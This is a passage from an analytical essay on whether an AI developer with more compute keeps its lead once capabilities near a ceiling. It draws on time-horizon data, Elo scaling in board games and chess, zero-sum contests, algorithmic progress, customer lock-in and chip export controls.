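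| 2027 | 9 hours | 1.2 hours | 8 hours | 6 points |
| 2030 | 318 hours | 8 hours | 310 hours | 1.5 points |

By 2030 the two developers are almost equal on four-minute tasks, but the leader can handle tasks that take two working months, while the follower can handle only those that take a working day. The actual frontier is already far beyond the 2027 row, but a faster trend wouldn't change the pattern.

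Measuring the gap in hours exaggerates the divergence somewhat, because at a fixed compute ratio the gap grows in hours but stays constant in doublings of the time horizon. Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A follower could multiply its horizon quickly in that range without gaining much ability.

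### Steps that depend on each other

The step formula assumes that steps are independent, but Sinha and colleagues' own experiments contradict this. In one version of the adding exercise, models gave a running total after every word without reasoning first. Most were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best of the smaller open-weight models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. If steps were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step would take 69 steps to fall below 50%.

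Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, models made more errors later, and larger models were no less prone to this. But reasoning models' accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, so the problem may mainly affect an older generation of models.

METR's data also don't fit the formula. If steps fail independently, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whatever the error rate, but in METR's original paper the ratio was about 5. For a task five times as long as a model's 50% horizon, the formula predicts success 3% of the time, while a logistic curve with METR's slope gives 20%. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed.

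Models can also correct mistakes, which the formula doesn't allow for. If a model with 99% accuracy per step corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1% and its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. This may partly explain why horizons have grown so much faster than training loss has fallen. Followers can also use correction to lengthen their horizons with little compute, for example by running automatic tests on code after every change. Telling a model to check its work is less effective, and in Sinha and colleagues' experiments it didn't fully stop errors from causing more errors.

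But some mistakes can't be caught. A client may leave out a requirement, or an instruction may have two reasonable readings. If even the most capable model gets one step in 1,000 wrong in this way, and each such mistake ruins the task, no model can have a 50% time horizon beyond 693 steps. Time horizon is unbounded only if the rate of fatal errors can keep falling towards zero. Asking the client questions would help, though the number of useful questions doesn't depend on compute alone.

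### Running a model for longer

Besides training, a developer can use compute on a long task by letting an agent work for longer, but the returns seem to flatten. Fogelson and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the costs of AI agents also rising exponentially?* (2025) as evidence of sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks.

Repeated attempts show how this can happen. If a model tries a problem k times and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer, the pass rate often follows

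log(pass rate) ≈ a × k^b,

where a and b are negative. With a = −1 and b = −0.5, one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, 10 attempts 73%, 100 attempts 90% and 1,000 attempts 97%. A leader that can afford ten times as many attempts as the follower is 36 points ahead at first, but only 6 points ahead when it makes 1,000 attempts and the follower makes 100.

How much extra work helps depends on its form. In the adding exercise, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't chain more than six steps when it had to answer at once, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. Taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped. Even so, if running a model longer eventually stops helping, a follower can't fully make up for a weaker model that way, and a leader gains little from having more compute to run its model. A lasting lead in time horizon would then have to come mostly from training.

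### Tasks without an answer key

METR's evidence comes mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting levels. Agents do worse when tasks are messy or when a person judges the whole result.

This selection could make progress look faster than it is. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check an answer, which is also where METR can most easily write tests. For its November update, METR therefore asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though the best, by Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.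 METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't yet say how quickly models are improving at them.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's published data on its staff's use of AI, and about 9 minutes from Google's. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to infer the METR horizons from ECI scores, and some tasks employees assign may be impossible. But one would expect a large difference if tidy tasks are easier for AI.

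Models can still improve a great deal at ordinary work, so leaders won't soon run out of useful things to get better at. But if progress depends on automatic checking, models could stop improving at judgement-heavy work well before they reach any limit of the work itself, and followers would catch up there.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on less tidy work. It gives agents projects that freelancers had completed for pay and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

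The best agent still fails on most projects, so a better model would be worth more to many clients. All six models also fell short in Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work.

That room could disappear quickly. In 13 months, the odds of success on the index rose 27-fold. Another 27-fold rise would bring the best score to 95% by about the end of 2027. The index stops at 100%, so followers must eventually catch up on it. The 20-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is to be expected near the middle of an S-shaped curve, where gaps in points are widest.

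The index also gives no extra credit for work that is better than the professional's. An agent that designs a slightly better logo than the freelancer gets the same credit as one that designs a far better logo. Clients might not notice the difference, but if they would pay for it, the work has a higher ceiling than the test.

### Unsolved mathematics

Mathematics is an even clearer example of a subject that extends beyond its tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A compute leader can gain at most two more percentage points on that test, but it can still try unsolved problems.

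AI systems have been solving these too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

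So mathematics had room for progress beyond the limits of human mathematicians. But a list of 100 problems is finite. At the recent pace, the other 68 would be solved in about 13 months, though they may well be harder than the first 32. In forecasting, unlike in mathematics, AI has matched the best people without clearly passing them.

Mathematicians will never run out of new problems to set, even if AI systems solve every problem on a particular benchmark. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can decide every mathematical question, so some questions will always be beyond any given system. The proof doesn't show how many of those questions more compute could answer, or whether the answers would matter to anyone.

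### Could a ceiling be close without showing?

Steady growth so far is weak evidence that growth will continue. METR points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

Suppose the time horizon H approaches a limit K along a logistic curve. Its growth rate is then 1 − H/K times what it would be with no limit. When H is a tenth of K, growth is only 10% slower, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 4 months. Choices in the analysis can change the doubling time by nearly as much. If today's horizon is 40 hours, the data could therefore hardly rule out a ceiling of 400 hours (ten working weeks), which exponential growth would reach in about a year.

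There is no positive evidence of such a ceiling either. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November the longest horizon was about 40 hours, so growth was near the high end of her forecast.

### Endless problems, limited value

Even if AI can keep taking on longer tasks, the extra length may not be worth much. Sinha and colleagues suggest that task length could indicate economic value, since employers often pay people by time. But this link holds only while employers have tasks that long.

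Suppose a company's longest task takes one working day. A model with a one-day horizon completes that task half the time. If the slope of METR's curve stays the same, a one-week horizon raises the success rate to 80%, a one-year horizon to about 99% and a ten-year horizon to 99.9%. When a leader's horizon grows from one year to ten, this company therefore gains less than one percentage point. A company that wants AI to run a ten-year research programme would gain much more from the same advance.

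The same applies to unsolved problems. If they are ranked by value and each is worth half as much as the one before, solving them all is worth at most twice as much as solving the first, however many there are. A follower that solves the top ten gets 99.9% of that maximum. But if the second problem is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total value has no limit. A leader that solves 1,000 problems gets 7.5 times the value of the first, and a follower that solves 100 gets 5.2 times. If the leader always solves ten times as many, its lead stays at about 2.3 times the value of the first problem, just as a fixed compute ratio keeps a constant gap under logarithmic returns.

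## Does a small lead still matter when AI systems compete directly?

In a chess match, a lawsuit or a cyberattack, an AI system's success depends on how good the opponent's AI system is, if the opponent has one, whereas its success at processing invoices doesn't depend on anyone else's system. Even when two systems would both beat any human, one can be strong enough to keep beating the other.

### Elo ratings

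Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player 100 points behind therefore expects to score 36%. That could mean 36 wins and 64 losses in 100 games, or 72 draws and 28 losses. Players gain points when they do better than the formula predicted. If K is the largest possible change from one game, a win against an equal opponent adds K/2, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains.

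The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a player rated 100 points below an opponent has an expected score of 36%, whether the two are beginners or superhuman programs. The chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3547 in July 2021, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). That was 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest rating any human had reached. By the formula, Carlsen at his peak would have scored about 2% against Stockfish and 4% against a program 100 points weaker. These percentages are rough. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to rate the program on a human scale, because a human would first have to win or draw at least a handful of games against it.

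Elo ratings measure Bradley–Terry strength on a logarithmic scale. If two players have strengths A and B, the first player's expected score is A / (A + B). Fogelson and colleagues credit Toby Ord with comparing this to a lottery in which each player holds as many tickets as its strength and a single draw picks the winner. A 100-point Elo lead is like holding 178 tickets against 100. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with the opponent's ability in place of the task's difficulty.

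### Scaling experiments in board games

If a player's rating rises by c points with every tenfold increase in compute, its strength rises as compute to the power c/400. A leader with r times the follower's compute then expects to score

1 / (1 + r^(−c/400)).

This depends only on the compute ratio, so under logarithmic returns the leader keeps winning the same share of games as both sides improve.

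In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) tested how ratings change with compute in Hex, a game where two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. Versions of the models saved at intervals during training then played about 700 million games against each other.

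On every board, ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, then stopped at the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Hex has no draws, and the first player wins if both sides play perfectly. Each side moved first in half the games, so the best models and MoHex won equally often.

Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), using Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to line up four and five pieces respectively. They repeated each training run six times and compared 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. In both games, ratings rose by about 220 points for each tenfold increase in compute until the agents approached perfect play. The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 points of a perfect player's rating, so they would score at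 least 48.6% against one.

For chess and Go, Thompson and colleagues used historical records instead of experiments. They compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each used during play, and did the same for 104 results from Go programs since 1990.

| Game | Rating gain per tenfold compute | Score with twice the compute | Score with ten times the compute |
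|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Chess | 242 | 60% | 80% |
| Go | 246 | 60% | 80% |

The chess and Go figures are weaker evidence, because programmers also found better algorithms as computers got faster. A study cited by Thompson and colleagues found that a modern chess algorithm could have matched the world champion on an ordinary 1994 computer. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings but only 49% in Go.

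A rating can stop rising before play is perfect. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that agents for the board games Oware and Checkers got weaker once their networks passed a certain size. In Oware, different training settings produced higher ratings, so the agents hadn't reached a ceiling. The larger networks had become better at judging late positions that matter little and worse at judging important early ones. A follower that saw the leader stall this way could wrongly conclude that it only had to reach the same level.

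### Chess near perfect play

As chess players make fewer mistakes, more of their games end in draws. The Spectator (2022) reports that 75% of games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five championship matches. According to the Stockfish project, top programs of similar strength draw close to 100% of their games from balanced openings.

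Draws limit how large a rating gap can be. If 90% of games end in draws, a program that wins all the others scores only 55%, which corresponds to a small lead of 35 rating points over an opponent that never wins.

Stockfish's *Useful data* shows this happening between Stockfish 14 (2021) and Stockfish 17 (2024). The programs played each opening twice, swapping colours, so that neither benefited from a better starting position.

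| Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 | 10 seconds per side | 60 seconds per side |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap, balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Rating gap, openings that favour one colour | 165 | 164 |
| Pairs of games won for each pair lost, balanced openings | 31 | 103 |
| Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to draw level | 6 times | 16 times |

Both programs also got a little extra time for each move. When both have more time, the older program loses fewer games and comes closer in rating. But it needs a larger multiple of the newer program's time to match the newer one, so by that measure it is further behind. The rating gap hardly changes in games that start from openings favouring one colour, where draws are rarer.

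Extra compute also improves play less than it used to. If the historical slope still held, a program with four times as long to think should score 70%. But in Rebel's *time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 scored only 55% with 16 seconds against a copy of itself with 4, and 87% of the games were draws. Stockfish has also improved less over time in slower games, gaining 395 points in fast games from January 2020 to January 2026 but only 225 in the slowest ones, according to the Computer Chess Index (2026).

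Some enthusiasts think chess programs have reached the ceiling. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski played two recent versions of Stockfish against each other without fixed openings. They drew 98 of 100 games, then all 100 when Uski doubled the time, and Uski declared chess solved. Another forum member replied that this doesn't strictly prove that perfect play leads to a draw. Two versions of the same program could also share a weakness that neither exploits.

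Correspondence chess shows what happens when human competitors all have programs this strong. The rules let players consult programs, and they have days to consider each move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a veteran player recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. By the 32nd championship, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

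### How long can compute decide the winner?

Suppose a leader and a follower play Hex, and the leader always has ten times the follower's compute. While both are improving, the follower is 500 Elo points behind and wins about 5% of games. The leader then reaches perfect play and can't improve further. The follower keeps improving, and by the time its compute has grown another tenfold, it also plays perfectly and wins half the games.

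If neither side comes near perfect play or frequent draws, the rating gap never closes. At the Connect Four slope, a leader with ten times the compute keeps scoring 78% against the follower. If the follower's budget is flat and the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year, as in the earlier example, the gap grows by about 122 points a year. If the two start equal, the follower's score falls to 33% after one year and 3% after five. Both sides' scores against any fixed opponent still approach 100%. This is why Fogelson and colleagues classify strength as "mighty" and win rate, which can't exceed 100%, as "meek". But the follower's win rate against an opponent that keeps improving can fall even as the follower plays better.

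Chess, Go and Hex all have perfect strategies, but finding one may take more compute than a developer has. In Jones's experiments, adding one row and one column to the Hex board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A 9×9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued to 19×19, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much compute, or nearly 100,000 years on the same card. The leader could therefore keep an advantage on a 19×19 board for a long time, even though a ceiling exists.

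Some optimal strategies need almost no compute. A player who chooses at random in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against any opponent, however powerful. Jones notes that Elo ratings are uninformative about this game, because they are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Where that assumption fails, a follower may do well with a strategy that works specifically against the leader.

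### Prizes for coming first

One competitor can take all the titles even when the contests are close. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, organisers choose the openings so that the programs can't play safely for a draw in every game. Draws made up 61% of the games in season 18, according to the blog My TCEC Experience (2020), and 47% in season 27, according to its *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). Stockfish scored between 52 and 59 points out of 100 in every final from season 23 to season 29, based on figures in Blass (2026), *TCEC S29 Superfinal*. It won all seven finals, and its season 29 title was its 12th in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the superfinal*.

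Fogelson and colleagues point out that their theorems don't cover rewards that depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest on a test, the leader could keep winning contracts even as the difference in scores shrinks towards zero. Chance can weaken this effect, because the better model doesn't always come first. The leader's advantage then depends on how many rounds decide the prize.

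A lead that barely affects a single game almost guarantees the result of a long enough match. In a contest without draws, a follower 10 rating points behind has a 48.6% chance of winning one game, a 39% chance of winning a 101-game match and a 0.2% chance of winning a 10,001-game match.

### Trading and entertainment

Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading, law and entertainment as examples of zero-sum competition, where value comes only from doing better than an opponent. In trading, if two firms' systems notice the same slightly mispriced share, the faster one can take the profit, even if it is only a microsecond ahead.

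Trading on forecasts depends more on luck, since nobody can predict all the news that moves prices. But a small advantage adds up over thousands of trades, as it does for the player in the 10,001-game match. Compute is only one of a trading firm's inputs, so a follower with private data or cheaper funding might still earn more than a leader with a better model.

In entertainment, companies compete for limited audience attention, but tastes differ. A slightly worse film can still find an audience, so small differences in quality matter less than small differences in speed do in trading. Pilz and colleagues also note that better AI could make such markets grow. A follower could then lose market share and still earn more than before.

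### Lawsuits

A lawsuit is more like a single game than a long match, and one side usually starts with an advantage. Suppose strong evidence helps a side as much as a rating bonus would. With evenly balanced evidence, a side whose AI is 100 points weaker wins 36% of the time, instead of the 50% it would win with an equal AI. If the evidence is worth 300 points to that side, it wins 76% of the time instead of 85%, and at 800 points, 98% instead of 99%.

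The better AI matters most when a small change can alter the result. In chess, a level position between top programs is usually a safe draw, while a position that favours one side is closer to the border between a draw and a win. Openings that favour one colour therefore make the stronger program's advantage larger.

There may also be a ceiling on legal argument. Once both sides have found every relevant precedent and every weakness in the evidence, a better model can't add much, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the judge or jury. But even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning a $100 million dispute is worth $1 million on average, so a client may pay a great deal for a small lead.

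### Cyber attack and defence

A hacker can fail thousands of times and needs only one success. If a defender stops 99.9% of attacks, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks gets through. If the defender stops 99.99%, the chance falls to 10%, so a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in reliability matters a great deal.

Real attacks often aren't independent, because many of them use the same flaw. If the defender fixes every flaw that an attacker could exploit, further attacks will fail even if the attacker has far more compute. This would be an optimum similar to perfect play. But new code can introduce flaws, so the defender may have to reach this optimum again after every update.

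A single rating may not describe such a contest well. Fogelson and colleagues note that one model may be better at finding vulnerabilities, which can help attackers, and another better at writing patches or detecting intrusions. Kimi K3's weak results on hacking tests, for example, don't show how well it would repair software. A follower could therefore be far behind in attack and nearly level in defence, or the reverse.

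Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to protect others, for instance by selling tools that detect attacks automatically. Even near a performance ceiling, a leader could run more copies of its model, or faster ones, and check more software in the same time. Whether this is enough depends on how strongly the technology favours attack. Pilz and colleagues cite a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. The balance varied widely between military technologies, and missiles probably favoured the attacker. Biological attacks may be even harder to defend against, since even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker model.

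## What can keep a leader ahead despite a ceiling?

A ceiling lets followers catch up only if they share in improvements to chips and algorithms and the ceiling doesn't move. Even then, a leader whose model is no better than anyone else's may be able to run more copies of it or keep customers who find it hard to switch.

### Improvements that favour large developers

The catch-up examples assumed that a better algorithm multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which changes were responsible for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

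Researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, the total gain was still less than a factor of 100.

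They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach the best level they compared. Epoch AI's figures of 6.3 and 26, given earlier, come from these experiments. Extending the trend to the compute of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the transformer and from a better way of dividing compute between model size and training text. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

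Their figures imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM becomes about 2.2 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. The ratio of their effective compute, meaning the compute an LSTM would have needed for the same performance, then rises from 10 to 22.

Scale-dependent progress harms the follower less than it seems to when the measure has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues point out that it doesn't change which gaps eventually close. Like faster shared progress, it can even make them close sooner. In the flat-budget example, a loss curve steeper by a third, roughly the difference between the two designs, would make the gap peak at about 2.5 years instead of 3.3.

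It is uncertain how much of algorithmic progress favours large scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that most of it has. Epoch AI is more cautious, because the estimate behind this claim extrapolates from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude and leaves out most of the gains from better data. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that favour large scales.

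Some later evidence supports the idea. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, the efficiency gain also seems to grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another of 20-fold at 10^20. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports newer changes whose benefit increases with scale, though the gain is only 1.55-fold at 10^20 operations. But some improvements work the other way. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering out poor training data helped small runs but eventually harmed large ones.

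Large developers may also be better placed to discover methods that need scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so its value became clear only later. Josephson's team got a combined 3.5-fold gain from three improvements that work at any size, while other studies found a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer.

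The experiments in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* used only one model size, so they can't show that gains grow with scale. A commenter on the paper's copy on the forum LessWrong raised this objection and added that researchers first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale. If that is typical, a follower can still find important methods, even if a leader gains more from them.

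### Secret methods

A leader can also keep an improvement to itself. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but released almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods spread through leaks, staff who change employers and rivals who have the same idea. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which their own teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers.

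Fogelson and colleagues reply that on a bounded measure, followers still catch up eventually if some progress reaches everyone. Cheaper chips alone would be enough, but the wait could be very long. The table below varies how much of the leader's algorithmic progress reaches the follower in the flat-budget example, where chips improve 1.4-fold a year and the leader's algorithms improve 2.8-fold.

| Follower's algorithms improve | Largest gap in loss | Year of largest gap | Gap in year 10 | Gap in year 20 |
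|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold a year (everything shared) | 0.20 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1.7-fold a year | 0.34 | 4.1 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Not at all | 0.55 | 5.8 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

All three gaps shrink to zero in the limit. But if the follower gets no better algorithms, the gap after 20 years is still larger than the largest gap under full sharing.

The bottom row is unlikely. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods are hard to hide for long, because they become more obvious as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat a carefully tuned LSTM by a wide margin. A follower also has less to discover when it reproduces something that already exists. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a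 follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in under seven months. Some of that speed may come from distillation, which the leader can restrict.

Private methods have also mattered less at the frontier than elsewhere. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, with firms' own methods contributing about as much as shared progress. But most of the improvement in the best models came from more compute. So up to early 2025, secrecy helped developers of small, efficient models more than it helped the leaders. That could change if AI systems take over AI research, because a developer with more compute could then run more of these systems and make efficiency gains faster.

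### New methods that raise the ceiling

When progress levels off, the cause may be a limit of the training method rather than the task. Suppose one method can bring a model to 100 points on an imaginary capability scale, and a later method can add another 100. The gains from each method follow an S-shaped curve in log compute, as steep as the one in the earlier logistic example. The leader always has ten times the follower's compute, both developers can use both methods, and each developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year.

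| Year | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 73 | 46 |
| 2 | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| 5 | 127 | 173 | 46 |
| 7 | 195 | 199 | 4 |

The follower seems to have caught up in year 2, but by year 5 the gap is as wide as it was at the start, even though the follower has the new method too. If the follower couldn't copy the method, it would be 73 points behind in year 5 and eventually 100 points behind, however much compute it added.

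If equally valuable methods keep arriving at regular intervals of log compute, capability rises in steps around a straight line. Returns are again logarithmic overall, and the gap widens and narrows but doesn't shrink over time. In the example, each method adds 100 points over five tenfold increases in compute, so the gap would average 20 points. But if each new method added only half as much as the one before, the total could never pass 200 points, and followers would eventually catch up for good.

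*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a model of this kind to METR's time horizons. The model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The language-model curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The paper argues that progress looks exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly just as gains from larger models and more data were slowing.

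With only 15 models in the data, other curves could fit as well. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve, with its midpoint in June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its limit at its midpoint, so this fit implied a ceiling of only a few hours. They presented it as a challenge to confident exponential forecasts, not as their own forecast. By November 2026 the longest horizon was about 40 hours, so a forecast based on that ceiling would have been wrong within about a year.

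According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the first reasoning models did about as well on three science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with roughly ten times the pretraining compute would have. A developer without the method therefore fell as far behind on those tests as if it had only a tenth of its compute. Several followers soon copied the method, which was much cheaper than buying ten times the compute.

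Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, while o1, an early reasoning model, led for just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead since GPT-4 lost first place has been about seven weeks. These figures measure how quickly any developer overtook the leader, and the new leader was often another company with a great deal of compute, so they are weaker evidence of how quickly small developers catch up.

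A better training recipe can also lower the limit on loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) restricted models to 200 million tokens of web text and asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute. With the standard recipe, models that were too large or trained on the text too many times began to memorize it and got worse on new text. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

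Training normally includes a mild penalty that keeps a model's internal numbers small. When Kim and colleagues made this penalty up to 30 times as strong, loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models, and making each model larger, lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. A model at that limit would give the correct token about 79% more probability, on a geometric average, than the best model from the standard recipe. A follower using the standard recipe couldn't close that gap with compute alone.

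The lower limits are extrapolations from models of four sizes, and they depend on text being scarce. When Kim and colleagues extended their curves to unlimited data, the limits for all three recipes were between 1.89 and 1.96. Better recipes therefore seem to extract more from limited text without changing the randomness of the text. That may still matter in practice, because pretraining compute has been growing about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

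Kim and colleagues published these recipes, so followers can use them too. The researchers also trained a single small model on the outputs of a group of eight models, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement at an eighth of the size. A leader that kept such a recipe secret would have a lower floor only until others worked it out.

### More copies of an equally good model

Suppose a leader and a follower have identical models for finding flaws in software, and each copy checks 100 files a day. The leader has enough chips for 10,000 copies and the follower for 1,000. The leader can check five million files in 5 days, while the follower needs 50 days. If both search for the same flaw in random order, the leader will usually find it first.

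The leader's advantage ends once both leader and follower have checked all the code, and returns when someone changes it. For other work, the advantage depends on demand. A company with only enough customer calls to keep 1,000 copies of an AI busy has no use for another 9,000, but a developer that serves thousands of such companies can use them. Fogelson and colleagues don't settle how much a developer gains by using extra compute to do more tasks, and they expect the answer to differ greatly between fields.

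Some work is also hard to divide. Suppose a project would take one copy of an AI 100 days, and 10 of those days go to steps that must be done in sequence. If copies can split the rest perfectly, 10 copies finish in 19 days, 100 copies in 10.9 days and 1,000 copies in 10.1 days. Going from 10 copies to 100 saves about eight days, while going from 100 to 1,000 saves less than one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a report in which Phil Trammell raises the same problem for millions of AI researchers, whose progress may depend on how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work.

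A leader can partly get around this limit by running each copy faster, which shortens even the steps that have to happen in sequence. It can also let each copy work longer, although the returns to that seem to flatten.

If a follower publishes its model's weights, the number of copies is no longer limited by the follower's own chips. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the copies in use around the world could outnumber the leader's. But each user can still run only as many copies as they can pay for.

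### Customers who stay

Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader could keep dominating a market after losing its technical advantage. Google, for instance, built its Bard chatbot into its search engine and office software, so people who already used those products had less reason to try a similar chatbot elsewhere.

Switching providers can also be expensive. Suppose a company pays the leader $10,000 a month, and a follower offers an equally good model for $8,000. If rewriting software and retraining staff would cost $30,000, the company would need 15 months to recover the cost of switching. It may well stay with the leader, especially if it expects the leader to cut prices.

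A larger developer also has an advantage because it can spread the cost of training over more customers. If training a model costs $1 billion, a leader with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a follower with 10 million has to recover $100. The access effect gradually removes the follower's disadvantage. Once progress has cut the cost of training the same model to $100 million, the follower also needs only $10 per customer. The leader could use its early profits to cut prices before then, or to shut out smaller competitors.

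Pilz and colleagues give no estimate of how strong these effects are. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, but a hospital that has built a model into its records system probably can't. Lock-in also protects a leader's sales without protecting its lead in capability, though the extra revenue could pay for the leader's next increase in compute. It wouldn't stop a follower from reaching a dangerous capability.

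### Export controls on chips

Governments restrict exports of advanced chips partly to slow a rival's AI progress. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that these restrictions can maintain a lasting gap where better performance is always valuable, but only delay the rival where performance has a ceiling, as long as the rival's effective compute keeps growing.

Chip controls can still delay a follower by years. In the flat-budget example, a follower with access to better chips every year reaches the leader's year-5 level in year 9.7. If controls keep the follower on its original chips and only its algorithms improve, it gets there in year 12.8, about three years later. For the leader's year-10 level, the delay is about six years. A government could use that time to prepare defences, but it couldn't count on the rival never getting there.

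How much the gap widens depends on the measure. If returns are logarithmic, cutting a follower's compute to a tenth of what it would have been lowers its ECI score by about 9 points for as long as the cut lasts. The same cut lowers its score by almost nothing on a test where both developers are already near the maximum.

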